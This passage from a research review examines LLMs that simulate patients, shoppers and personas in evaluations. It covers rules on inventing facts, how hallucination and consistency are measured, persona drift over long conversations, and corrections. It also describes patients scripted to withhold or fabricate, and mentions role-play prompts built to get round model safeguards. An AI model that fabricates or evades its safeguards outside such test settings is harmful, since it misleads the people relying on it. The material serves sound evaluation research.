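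The distinction between reflection and biography fails when an opinion implies an event. "I'd never let them operate on it again" expresses an attitude, but the word "again" implies that Marta has had an earlier operation. So does "I stopped trusting surgeons after the last one." If the trainee asks about the operation, the model can invent details, which openly breaks the rule, or take the remark back, which makes Marta contradict herself. A narrower rule might be "You may say how you feel about anything listed here." Marta could then worry about who will look after her father, but she couldn't resent a surgeon who isn't in her background. None of the published prompts described here uses this rule, so it is unclear whether models would follow it.

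In psychiatry, feelings cannot be separated from facts, because a patient who says that nothing is enjoyable any more is reporting a symptom of depression. Yang and colleagues treat the patient's mental state as part of the record and score doctors on how much of it they uncover. In their interviews, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recovered 85.4% of the information about patients' main complaints but only 55.7% of that about their mental state. If the patient could make up feelings, part of what the doctor had to find would change from one interview to the next.

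### Respondents told to be unreliable

Some designers want false or incomplete answers, because real patients give them. Luo and colleagues cite research in which 60% to 81% of patients said they had withheld medically relevant information from clinicians. Their benchmark measures how such answers affect diagnosis. For each of 85 cases, five AI doctors each interviewed one cooperative patient and 16 who were difficult in various ways. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played every patient, and another model wrote a script for each case that specified what to hide or distort.

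One case is a 59-year-old man with positional vertigo, brief spells of dizziness set off by moving the head. In the withholding version, he hides nine of his 15 key facts, including how short the episode was. He reveals them only after the doctor has asked directly, explained why the question matters and reassured him. In the fabricating version, he first says the episode lasted 10 to 15 minutes and later agrees it was closer to three. He also denies vomiting, then admits to it.

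| Patient | Correct diagnoses, average of five AI doctors |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | 78.8% |
| Withholding | 68.9% |
| Fabricating | 56.5% |
| Withholding and fabricating | 40.2% |

The doctors' accuracy fell by 9.9 percentage points when patients withheld information and by 22.4 when they fabricated it. Fabricating was the only single behaviour that significantly lowered the accuracy of all five doctors. It hardly reduced the amount of true information they collected, so the drop came from false information that misled them. Milder unreliability did much less harm, with patients who only contradicted themselves occasionally lowering accuracy by 3.1 points.

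Withholding and fabricating together reduced accuracy more than their separate effects would predict. If the two acted independently, accuracy would be about 0.689 × 0.565 / 0.788, or 49%, but it was 40%. The man with vertigo shows how this can happen. All five doctors diagnosed him correctly when he only withheld and when he only fabricated. When he did both, four of them diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke, because he no longer volunteered the true figure of three minutes, which would have corrected his false claim of 10 to 15.

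Unlike an ordinary fabrication, an instructed falsehood is known to the designer. The evaluator can check whether the doctor noticed the change from 15 minutes to three, and every doctor is given the same falsehood. This advantage is smaller if the model improvises its falsehoods. In another case, a patient with a dangerous reaction to an antipsychotic drug was instructed to fabricate and deny. He complained of a pounding headache, a sore neck and watery stools, none of which were among his key facts, and four of the five doctors diagnosed meningitis.

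Models that invent details unprompted are not necessarily good at doing so on request. In a pilot with all the difficult behaviours switched on, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out all nine scripted behaviours. GPT-5.1 carried out two and otherwise played a slightly reserved but cooperative patient. Smaller models were particularly bad at fabricating and speaking incoherently. In the main experiment, an LLM judged that the patient fully followed its instructions in 94.3% of the 70 sampled conversations that called for difficult behaviour.

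A respondent can also be difficult without stating anything false. Xie and colleagues search automatically for user personas that make an AI agent fail. The user must never fabricate, and must eventually provide any background detail the agent asks for directly. In ColBench, GPT-5.4's code passed 44.6% of the hidden tests with the ordinary user and 27.2% with the persona the search selected. LLM judges check the conversations, and those in which the user broke the task are excluded. Without such a check, the user's mistakes could be counted as the agent's failures.

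Poor memory can also make a respondent unreliable without dishonesty. Luo and colleagues mention PatientSim, a simulator that varies how well its patients remember things, and point out that a patient with poor recall may still cooperate fully. A designer could tell Marta, "You are bad with dates and often can't say when something happened." But if she must also say "I don't know" about anything missing from her background, that answer would sometimes mean she can't recall a fact that the trainee could recover with a better question, and sometimes that there is no fact to recover. One way to let an evaluator distinguish the two would be a hidden label on each answer, similar to the list of sources that MentalHospital's patients attach to theirs.

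### Evidence on the rules themselves

None of these studies ran the same respondents under two wordings of the rule. MentalHospital comes closest, since Yang and colleagues compared four versions of their patient. The simplest had the hospital record in its prompt, and the others added instructions on mood and manner, the memory look-up, or both.

| Version of the patient | Hallucination | Record covered | Realism (1 to 5) |
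|---|---|---|---|
| Record in the prompt | 7.8% | 72.4% | 2.12 |
| With mood and manner | 9.0% | 72.4% | 4.12 |
| With look-up | 4.5% | 84.8% | 3.55 |
| With both | 3.1% | 88.9% | 4.17 |

The look-up reduced hallucination by about two-fifths and made the patient more realistic. Instructions on mood and manner nearly doubled the realism score, but on their own they slightly increased hallucination. Similarly, Marta's most lifelike answer was invented. With the look-up, though, the same instructions were associated with less hallucination, so greater realism doesn't always come with more hallucination.

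The comparison can't show whether a differently worded rule would have done as well, because the look-up changes when the model sees information and the memories give it more detail to draw on. If the memories already describe a patient's sleepless nights, the model has less need to make up an account of them, whatever the rule.

Luo and colleagues found that their doctors coped better with missing information than with false information, which favours having the patient say "I'm not sure" over improvising when the purpose is to test a doctor. This evidence is indirect, because their withholding patients hid facts that a persistent doctor could still recover, and most of their fabrications were scripted to mislead. ClinDEF's patients improvise symptoms from a description of the correct disease, and these are more likely to help the doctor, so a rule like ClinDEF's could make a doctor model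 look better than it is.

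## How often respondents invent facts

Published rates of invention depend heavily on what researchers count. In *PatientSim*, Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) had language models play emergency department patients. Their preferred model, Llama 3.3 70B, contradicted the patient's background in only 2% of the sentences that touched on it, but 39% of its informative sentences contained something the background didn't mention.

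### Counting inventions

To count invented facts, an evaluator splits each answer into claims and compares each one with the background and the earlier conversation. The evaluator, usually an LLM judge, labels a claim supported if either source backs it, contradicted if either rules it out, and unsupported if neither mentions it. Greetings, questions and expressions of feeling usually don't count as claims.

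Suppose a trainee asks Marta to say a little about herself and her health. She replies: "I've driven a school bus for 11 years. My knee's been hurting for three weeks, mostly on the stairs. I take ibuprofen for it. I had a check-up in the spring."

| What she mentions | Her background | Label |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus driving | Listed | Supported |
| 11 years in the job | Listed | Supported |
| Three weeks of knee pain | Listed | Supported |
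| Stairs | Not mentioned | Unsupported |
| Ibuprofen | Not mentioned | Unsupported |
| Check-up in the spring | Last check-up six years ago | Contradicted |

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems*, turn such labels into a hallucination ratio:

*H*/(*H* + *R*).

They count entities, the specific things a message mentions. *R* is the number of entities the judge can trace to the user's profile or the conversation, and *H* is the number it can't. If each row of the table is one entity, *H* and *R* are both 3, so the ratio is 3/6, or 0.5. The ratio does not distinguish the false check-up from the ibuprofen. Counting only contradictions would give one in six, or 17%, and counting sentences that contain any invention would give three in four, or 75%.

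Li and colleagues simulated online shoppers who talk to an AI sales agent. They averaged the ratio over the messages in each conversation and then over 40 conversations. It was 5.8% for RecUserSim, 9.7% for their own simulator, Hesitator, 12.9% for PersonaLens and 25.5% for UserSimCRS. All four simulators ran on the same language model, so the more than fourfold difference must come from the prompts and programs around it. Li and colleagues suggest that RecUserSim did best because it revises each reply before sending it. They also gave the other three simulators Hesitator's main component, which makes shoppers put off a purchase when the choice is overwhelming. The ratio fell slightly in two of them and rose from 5.8% to 6.2% in RecUserSim.

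When a judge checks facts against the conversation, every mention of ibuprofen after Marta's first counts as supported. That is reasonable for a count of new inventions, but the conversation also includes the other speaker's words. If the trainee asks, "Does the ibuprofen help?" and Marta says it helps a bit, a judge who applied the definition literally would count the ibuprofen as supported because the trainee had mentioned it. Respondents who agree with false suggestions could therefore score well.

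Other evaluations use larger units. *ProMed* (2025) reports that a patient with a randomly assigned personality type was consistent with its supplied facts in 94.4% of 500 sampled exchanges. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians audited 32 conversations and judged each patient turn as a whole. A turn failed if it contained one or more unsupported or contradictory statements.

### Emergency patients who fill the gaps

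Kyung and colleagues built their simulated patients from real hospital records, using 24 profile items for each patient. Many earlier simulators answered "I don't know" when a question went beyond the profile. Kyung and colleagues argue that this prevents doctors from exploring different lines of reasoning, so they let the patient fill gaps with details that fit the rest of the profile.

A judge picks out the sentences in each answer that contain information, finds the profile items each one relates to and checks whether the sentence agrees with them. Separately, it looks for anything the profile doesn't specify. The labels differ from those in Marta's table. A sentence is "supported" if it relates to any profile item, even one it contradicts, and "unsupported" if it contains any new information. It can be both, as Marta's sentence about three weeks of pain on the stairs would be. For Llama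 3.3 70B, 79.6% of informative sentences were supported and 38.7% were unsupported, so about 18% were both.

When the study's eight models played patients, 32% to 49% of their informative sentences, depending on the model, added something to the facts they had been given. Contradictions were much rarer, at 2% to 6% of supported sentences, and were most common in the two smallest models.

Four clinicians then rated the plausibility of the unsupported sentences from Llama 3.3 70B, with three rating each sentence. The average was 3.91 out of 4, and even the strictest clinician averaged 3.78. Each clinician rated about 616 sentences and spent about six minutes on a conversation, or roughly 23 seconds per sentence, including the time to read the profile and the conversation. That is enough time to notice an absurd answer, but perhaps not to work out how a believable one affects the case.

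The high rating shows that the patients rarely said anything clinically odd, but even a plausible addition can make the diagnosis easier, as with ClinDEF's improvised symptoms. For example, a patient with a heart attack might mention pain spreading down the left arm. *VeriSim* (2026) raises a different objection, that prompting alone can't guarantee accuracy. A patient told to have memory loss, for instance, might make up a timeline that contradicts the medical record.

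### Details that experts accept

In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) allow some invention before the interview starts. A language model turns a psychiatric record into a life story and a list of facts, and labels each fact with its origin: the record, a limited elaboration based on the diagnosis, or character development. One profile describes a 30-year-old woman who fears serious illness. Her six months of fear come from the record, while her earlier warmth in small groups of family or friends is labelled character development. Under the study's rules, facts with that label may not serve as diagnostic evidence.

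Two psychology experts compared these patients with a simpler version that received only the raw record. Each of the 30 cases had both versions, and each expert interviewed one of the two. The expert noted a diagnosis, then read the original record and filled in a rating form.

The form has eight ratings of quality, one of overall authenticity and five yes-or-no flags for specific errors. A patient can invent details and still get full marks for fidelity, as long as the "added details remain compatible with the source rather than changing the underlying case". One flag covers new, unsupported information that is clinically important, and another covers contradictions of the record. If Marta mentioned that her father watches quiz shows, she would probably pass. The ibuprofen would probably get a flag, because a doctor examining a knee wants to know about painkillers.

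The experts flagged unsupported clinical facts in two of the 30 interviews with raw-record patients and in one of the 30 with profiled patients. These numbers are too small to show that the profiles reduce invention. One flag in 30 interviews is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 17%. The profiles had a clearer effect on excessive disclosure, which fell from 11 interviews to three, and on artificial expression, which fell from 12 to two. Only one expert reviewed each interview, so it is unknown whether a second expert would have flagged the same facts.

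### Checking during the conversation

A program can also check for invented facts during the conversation. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI educators explain discharge instructions to 320 role-played hospital patients. Llama 3.3 70B plays the patients, and a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, compares every answer with the patient's full prompt. The checker can report seven kinds of failure, including hallucination, role drift and unfaithfulness to the profile, and grades each as minor, moderate or severe.

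The program discards an answer only if the failure is severe. It then has the patient try again, and ends the conversation if the retries fail too. After a minor or moderate failure, the program keeps the answer in the conversation and adds a correction to the patient's prompt for the next turn. A small invented fact therefore still reaches the educator, who may respond to it.

The patients' instructions make hallucination hard to define. In 114 of the 320 cases, the prompt gives the patient partial recall and includes an instruction to fill gaps with "approximations or guesses presented as fact". If such a patient guesses the wrong year for an operation, the answer follows the prompt but contradicts the medical profile.

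Two emergency physicians talked to 48 of the patients and rated them on five criteria. On each criterion, at least 91% of their ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". The criterion closest to invention was whether the patient was medically coherent with its assigned scenario, which a patient could meet while inventing facts that fit the scenario.

Jang and colleagues do use a claim-by-claim check, but on the educator. An LLM judge splits the educator's words into clinical claims and decides whether the hospital's discharge note supports each one, contradicts it or does neither. On a sample of 80 claims, the judge's agreement with physicians was 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. The physicians' agreement with each other was only 0.67, so even doctors reading the same note can disagree about what it supports.

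The answer key can also contain invented facts. A language model built the key by extracting the discharge information that the educator had to teach, and the researchers checked it by hand. An LLM audit found 183 items that the hospital notes didn't support, and the researchers removed them before scoring.

### A life in 366 scenes

In 2025 the author Heather Renze had OpenAI models draft a book of 366 daily entries in her voice, each built around an anecdote from her life. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) reports how many of the anecdotes were confirmed by records of her life. The documented prompt contained a template, two sample days with some personal facts and a quotation for the day, but not her memoirs or other writing. The model's task was much like that of a respondent with a thin background whom an interviewer asks for a story, although it wrote diary entries rather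 than interview answers.

AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude compared the central scene of each entry with two memoirs, a 353,000-word collection of her writing and talks, and several other sources. They gave each scene one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The records confirm the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | Real person or setting, invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
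| Unverified | Nothing in the records matches | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The records show that it is false | 19 | 5.2% |

By this count, 96.7% of the scenes failed. Renze calls them verification failures and reserves "fabricated" for the 19 contradicted ones, since many events in people's lives leave no record. This distinction is needed for respondents modelled on real people, because their unsupported claims may happen to be true, but not for an invented character such as Marta.

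The most common failure was a scene that included a real employer, city or boat but that the records didn't confirm. Some falsehoods recurred, each turning up on four or five days in keyword searches: children Renze doesn't have, ocean crossings, an exaggerated role at Evernote and a car accident in adulthood (the real one happened in her teens). The few verified scenes were mostly career milestones or stories she had told in public for years.

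The audit also made mistakes. It flagged claims about her education as false, and Renze then confirmed that they were true. Two further AI raters each checked a sample of 60 days. They agreed with the original audit about whether a scene was verified in 95% and 98% of cases, but high agreement was likely because almost every scene failed. The three ratings differed more on the share of weak scenes, which ranged from 43% to 82%. For example, one entry mentions 80-hour weeks at Evernote, a real employer, but those hours aren't in the records. The original auditor called it unverified, and both later raters called it weak. The high overall failure rate is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by type.

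Newer models did no better with the same inputs. Renze repeated the task for 60 days with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, and new raters found no verified scenes in either set. GPT-5.4 then received excerpts from the records, with instructions to use only corroborated material and to say when it didn't know. This time ten of the 60 scenes passed and 83% failed.

The excerpts came from a keyword search based on the day's quotation, so many probably contained no usable story. The template still required one, which may explain why a ban on invention helped so little. The raters saw only excerpts, so they may have missed evidence that some scenes were true.

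### What the counts miss

Judges can easily miss an invented detail that fits the persona. For example, an LLM judge may label Marta's pain on the stairs as supported because her persona includes three weeks of knee pain. Using the same model as judge and respondent could make this worse. In Kyung and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the sentences and was also one of the eight models playing patients. The patients it played had the lowest share of unsupported sentences, 31.6%. Gemini may invent less than the other models, but it may also overlook additions that it would have made itself.

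A judge's mistakes can also cancel out in the total. Let *p* be the true share of inventions, *c* the share of them that the judge catches, and *f* the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then

*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If 20% of claims are inventions, and the judge catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags 18% of all claims. That is close to the true rate, even though the judge has missed nearly a third of the inventions and more than a fifth of its flags are wrong. Removing the flagged answers would therefore remove some good ones and keep many of the inventions.

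A single ratio also doesn't show how serious an invention is, since a made-up hobby and a made-up penicillin allergy each add one to *H*. And a respondent can improve its ratio by reciting its background up front. If Marta also gave her age, said she lives with her father and gave his age, *R* would rise from 3 to 6 and her ratio would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. She would still have invented the same three things, and the trainee would have less left to ask about.

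Short answers cause the opposite problem, because they contain so few claims. An answer with one claim can score only 0 or 1, and "I'm not sure" contains no claims, so the formula gives 0/0. Averaging over messages, as Li and colleagues do, gives a short message as much weight as a long one. Suppose one answer contains ten claims, one of them invented, and the next contains only one claim, also invented. The average of the two ratios is 55%, although only two of the 11 claims (18%) are invented.

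Finding no invented facts in a few short answers also doesn't show that a respondent rarely invents them. If an evaluator finds no inventions among *n* independent claims, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For a respondent who gave one fact in each of 16 answers, that is about 19%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 claims, so the evaluator would need to combine many interviews.

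Even a perfect count of invented facts would not show whether any of them changed the result of a test. If Marta invents the detail that her knee sometimes locks, which can be a sign of torn cartilage, a trainee may reach a sensible diagnosis that is wrong according to the answer key.

Believable additions can also make a case too easy to diagnose. In Mohammadi and colleagues' comparison, the experts' first diagnosis matched the intended one for 29 of the 30 profiled patients and 24 of the 30 raw-record patients. Mohammadi and colleagues see this as a sign that the profiles convey the intended diagnosis better. But the model that wrote the profiles was given the diagnosis and its official criteria, and the researchers acknowledge that elaborations based on the diagnosis can introduce cues. Some of the improvement may therefore come from symptoms that the profiles made clearer than the record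 justified, even though the experts flagged unsupported clinical facts in only one interview with a profiled patient.

A more direct test would be to delete the invented statements from a transcript and ask a second clinician for a diagnosis. If the diagnosis changed, the inventions mattered, however plausible they were. None of these studies reports such a test. An easier method would be for the case writer to list in advance the topics that could change the diagnosis, such as locking, swelling and old injuries in Marta's case, and for the evaluator to count inventions about those topics separately.

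## Consistency over a long conversation

If Marta improvises a fall on the ice and 20 questions later says she has never hurt that knee, an evaluator who compares each answer only with her background will miss the contradiction. Long conversations create more chances for such slips. The model can also gradually lose its assigned persona as the conversation grows longer, which is called persona drift.

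### Three kinds of consistency

A respondent can be consistent with its background, with its own earlier answers, and from one run to the next.

| Consistent with | How Marta could fail |
|---|---|
| Her background | She says her knee has hurt for a year. The background says three weeks. |
| Her earlier answers | She mentions the ice, then denies any old injury. |
| Other runs | She mentions the ice to one trainee and denies any old injury to the next. |

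Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, measure the first two separately. Their LLM judge *J* returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they are not. For a prompt *P* and answers *r*₁ to *r*ₜ, with *T* answers in all, the scores are

*C* = (1/*T*) Σₜ *J*(*P*, *r*ₜ)

*C*(earlier answers) = (1/(*T* − 1)) Σₜ minᵢ﹤ₜ *J*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ₜ), starting from the second answer.

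Because the second formula takes a minimum, an answer counts as inconsistent if it conflicts with even one earlier answer. This makes the score stricter as a conversation grows. If the judge wrongly marked 1% of pairs as conflicting, it would flag the 30th answer in a conversation about 25% of the time, even if the respondent never contradicted itself.

Abdulhai and colleagues had three small open-weight models play chat partners, students and mental health patients in conversations of 10 to 60 turns. As a chat partner, Llama-8B scored 0.99 for consistency with its earlier answers but only 0.62 for consistency with its prompt, so its answers fit together but often didn't match the person described. As a patient, it scored 0.68 and 0.66 on the same two measures. A common failure was for a depressed patient to become cheerful after a few turns with the therapist.

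### Why improvised facts are fragile

Unlike her background, Marta's fall on the ice exists only in the transcript. If the surrounding program drops old messages to save money, or replaces them with a summary that leaves out the fall, the model has no record of it and will improvise a second answer, which may contradict the first.

Keeping the whole transcript in the prompt prevents this loss but doesn't guarantee consistency. The patients played by Llama-8B often contradicted themselves, although the model appears to have received the full conversation each time.

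A designer could also record improvised facts. After each answer, a program would extract anything new Marta had said about herself and add it to her background. Keeping the record for later runs would help with the third kind of consistency too, because every trainee would meet a Marta who had slipped on the ice. Someone would have to check the record first, or a damaging invention would become a permanent part of the case. None of the studies in this section tests such a record, so the argument for it is based on how the models work. If the prompt tells a respondent to contradict itself, as with some of Luo and colleagues' difficult patients, the evaluator should not count those contradictions.

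### The same person in a new run

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency across runs with personas that had low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. Seven models wrote about a typical workday and then filled in a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36, with 50 runs for each combination of model, persona and prompt wording. Three LLM raters scored the accounts without seeing the personas.

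The assigned persona accounted for 92% of the variation in the self-reports and 90% of the variation in the raters' scores. Differences between runs with the same set-up accounted for only about 7%. This share is small partly because the personas ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones, which makes the differences between runs look minor. Self-reports for the moderate persona still had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The questionnaire also doesn't cover biographical facts, so two runs could get the same score while describing different jobs and families.

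Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, compared surveys, essays, social media posts and chats. Five models, with up to 70 billion parameters, played personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or political stance, five times each. An LLM judge labelled the trait that each open-ended text expressed, and the surveys had their own scoring keys. The measure of consistency was normalised entropy,

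*H* = −Σ *P*(*x*) log *P*(*x*) / log *n*,

where *P*(*x*) is the share of texts with label *x* and *n* is the number of possible labels. It is 0 if every text gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly spread. A persona that came across as happy nine times out of ten would score 0.47, so a few lapses raise the entropy a lot.

For Qwen-2.5 32B, entropy was 0.18 for happiness, 0.21 for occupation, 0.25 for personality and 0.41 for political stance. Across all five models, surveys, essays and posts were more consistent than chats. In chats, traits in the prompt were not significantly more consistent than traits the prompt didn't mention.

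The scoring partly explains this result, so it may be less bad for interviews than it sounds. Reusens and colleagues count a neutral answer as inconsistent, even though a pilot persona has no particular reason to mention flying when talking about music. Their longest chats also had only two replies from the persona, too few to show drift.

When the prompt didn't specify a trait, the models fell back on stereotypes and defaults. Sad personas came across as more introverted than happy ones, and in Qwen every occupation except the economist came across as extroverted. Without other instructions, the models tended to sound happy, agreeable, conscientious and open to experience. They did not reliably stay antagonistic or careless.

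### Over 100 rounds with Gaston and HAL 9000

Researchers have known about drift since at least 2024, when, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a study by Li and others found it within eight rounds of LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested much longer conversations. They describe each reply as

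*r*ₜ = *f*(*p*, *h*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ),

where *p* is the system prompt with the persona, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the history of messages and replies so far, and *u*ₜ is the user's new message. The persona stays the same length while the history grows. By the end of the longest dialogue, a paragraph about the character stood before a history as long as a novel.

Seven models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 families played eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, Michael Scott from *The Office*, the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. Each model also ran without a persona as a baseline. In the interview-style dialogues, the user asked 102 questions, such as where the character grew up. In the task-oriented dialogues, the user sent 102 requests taken from real chatbot conversations, such as for a four-day plan for Lyon or a shortbread recipe. Each dialogue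 ran twice, with the messages in a different order.

To measure change, Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut every dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no messages to all 102, and asked the same test questions at each point. The tests covered the character's personality and life, general instructions, and requests that a model should or should not refuse. An LLM judge also rated the dialogue replies for knowledge of the character, style and staying in role.

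All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on, and fell further in the task-oriented ones. The characters' personality scores moved away from their correct values and towards those of the model without a persona. The number of word patterns that distinguished the characters from that model also fell by 41%. Examples of these patterns are "Magnificent" for Gemini as Gaston and "As an AI" for Gemini without a persona. After 102 interview questions, Gemma 3 27B as Lestat answered a question about crack by calling itself a safe and helpful AI assistant.

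Answers to questions about the character's own life and expertise got worse in interview-style dialogues as well as in the other setting, with no significant difference between the two. Answers from larger models declined less, but even those from the largest declined significantly.

Every dialogue fit within its model's context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The dialogue that came closest to its limit used 96,000 of 131,000 tokens.

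Personas of ordinary people might be more or less consistent than these characters. Gaston is described in the model's training data as well as in the prompt, which gives the model a second source for his manner and history that it lacks for Marta. But Marta has no catchphrase to maintain, and her everyday way of talking may be easier to keep up than a vampire's.

The replies were also far longer than those of most respondents. The longest dialogues had 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, depending on the model, or roughly 600 to 1,100 per round. If Marta answered in two short sentences, 102 questions and answers might total 6,000 tokens, which these models reached within about ten rounds. Short answers would delay drift considerably if it depends on the amount of text, but not if it depends on the number of exchanges. The study didn't vary reply length, and its models date from 2025 or earlier.

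### Students, employees and newer models

Later experiments fill part of this gap. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, play students and employees with different levels of ADHD symptoms. Each respondent talked to a neutral listener for nine exchanges. After every third exchange, it filled in a questionnaire about itself, and LLM raters scored what it had just said.

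For students with severe symptoms, the self-reports changed by 0.1 points out of 36, while the raters' scores fell by 4.0. The respondent could still describe its character correctly when asked, but it showed less of that character in conversation. This is a problem for tests that rely on asking. *SPASM* (2026), for example, puts the same questions about the persona to the model before and during a conversation and calculates

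Drift = 1 − cos(*E*(*A*₀), *E*(*A*ₜ)),

where *E* turns an answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, *A*₀ is the answer before the conversation and *A*ₜ is the answer at turn *t*. A respondent like these students might pass such a test while its behaviour faded.

The decline almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the listener with nine set questions about lectures, group work and homework. The raters' scores then fell by only 0.1 points, 97% less than in the free conversations. Such questions keep prompting the student to talk about its symptoms, so some of the drift in the free conversations may have been a change of subject, as Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues acknowledge. An interviewer who follows a topic guide should see less drift.

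In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B in conversations of 28 messages. Without any countermeasure, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54. A change of subject is a weaker explanation here, because the listener had instructions to keep the conversation on the same three topics. Newer models evidently still drift, and can do so in far fewer than 100 rounds.

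### Inside the model

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation history dilutes the effect of the persona description. But length can't be the whole explanation. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested AI assistants in long programming sessions. In one session of 1,242 turns, the model lost more of its usual assistant manner than after filler text of the same length. The effect varied widely across 23 models and was absent in some.

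In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default persona in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged its activations for each role. These averages varied most along a direction with fantastical characters at one end and assistant-like professions at the other, and the default assistant was close to the professions. They define the Assistant Axis as the model's average activation as an assistant minus its average across the roles it fully played. A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its default persona.

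They then changed the activations. When they gave Qwen the role of an economist and asked where it came from, its answer named the company that had developed it. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, the answer gave its birthplace as São Paulo. A stronger push often led to mystical or theatrical language. The method can make a model play its role more fully, but it can also produce invented biography, such as the São Paulo birthplace, that a designer may not want.

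Their second method, activation capping, keeps an assistant from drifting. It replaces the activations *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0),

where *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it. If the position is below the threshold *τ*, the formula raises it to *τ*. Otherwise nothing changes. Capping reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards by nearly 60%, without lowering the combined score on four ability tests.

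A respondent has the opposite problem, because it drifts towards the assistant persona. Replacing the minimum in the same formula with a maximum would set an upper limit, but the experiments did not test whether this keeps a respondent in character.

The study may still help explain why models lose a persona faster when given tasks than when interviewed. In conversations of up to 15 turns, practical requests kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. The latest user message predicted a model's position well (*R*² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect). Requests for recipes and travel plans may move a role-playing model back toward the assistant end in the same way, though Lu and colleagues did not give the models a persona in these conversations.

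Jeong and colleagues' user direction, the average difference between reflecting on a dialogue as its user and as its assistant, is closer to a respondent's situation. They calculated it from 720 dialogues balanced across 24 topics. To push the model towards the user role, they replaced *h* with

*h* + *α*‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖,

where *v* is now the user direction, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and *α* sets the strength of the push.

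In a test with simulated maths students, the strongest change to the model's activations (*α* = 0.3) raised similarity to real students from 2.61 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. All of the gain came from writing style. The change also exaggerated the students' confusion, with 57% of messages expressing doubt, compared with 34% for real students and 39% without the change. A prompt that included the student's profile and usual message length, along with step-by-step reasoning, scored much higher, at 3.50, without any change to the activations.

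Jeong and colleagues also measured activation along the user direction in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages. It declined over the conversation with all four prompts given to the simulated user. Activation was highest on average with demographic labels, but it also fell most sharply with them. This decline is the most direct sign of drift inside a simulated user, but activation doesn't measure how well the model plays a particular person. Detailed profiles produced lower activation than a prompt with only a goal, although profiles had made the maths students much more realistic.

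### Restating the persona

Leins and colleagues compared three kinds of correction. The first was a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt, and the second repeated the whole persona. For the third, a separate model compared the respondent's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote an instruction about whatever had changed. The first two were given either on a fixed schedule or when a detector found drift, and the third only when the detector found drift. Each correction was included only for the respondent's next reply.

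| Correction | First score | Last score | Reduction in later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Reminder, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

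The percentages leave out the steep decline before the first correction, which came after message 8. From the first score to the last, respondents without any correction lost 19.9 points, while those with specific instructions lost 7.7, about 61% less. An earlier first correction might have prevented more of the loss. Waiting for a detector to trigger corrections had no significant advantage over a fixed schedule, so the schedule is the better choice for most designers.

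The 87% also overstates how well the method works. The model that wrote the instructions had the respondent's scores on the same 18 symptoms that the raters used to measure success, so it could tailor the instructions to that measure. Its target was the respondent's behaviour in the first four messages, so the instructions would preserve any errors in that early portrayal.

Restating the whole persona helped only briefly. On the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points between measurements when the persona was restated in between, and fell by 5.2 when it wasn't. This suggests that repeating the persona before every answer might help, but restating it five times instead of three barely reduced the overall decline. Putting a short version of the background after the transcript, where SparkMe's prompt already has its rules, would be easy to test.

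### Retrieving relevant facts

A memory look-up like MentalHospital's could also search the transcript. If the trainee asked about old injuries, it would find the mention of the fall on the ice. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggested retrieving relevant parts of the dialogue but did not test this. Leins and colleagues cite two studies in which retrieving persona knowledge made role-play more consistent, but they give no figures.

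MentalHospital's look-up reduced hallucination, but it retrieved facts from a hospital record, not facts the patient had improvised. The comparison also didn't measure whether the benefit lasted as the conversation grew longer.

### Training for consistency

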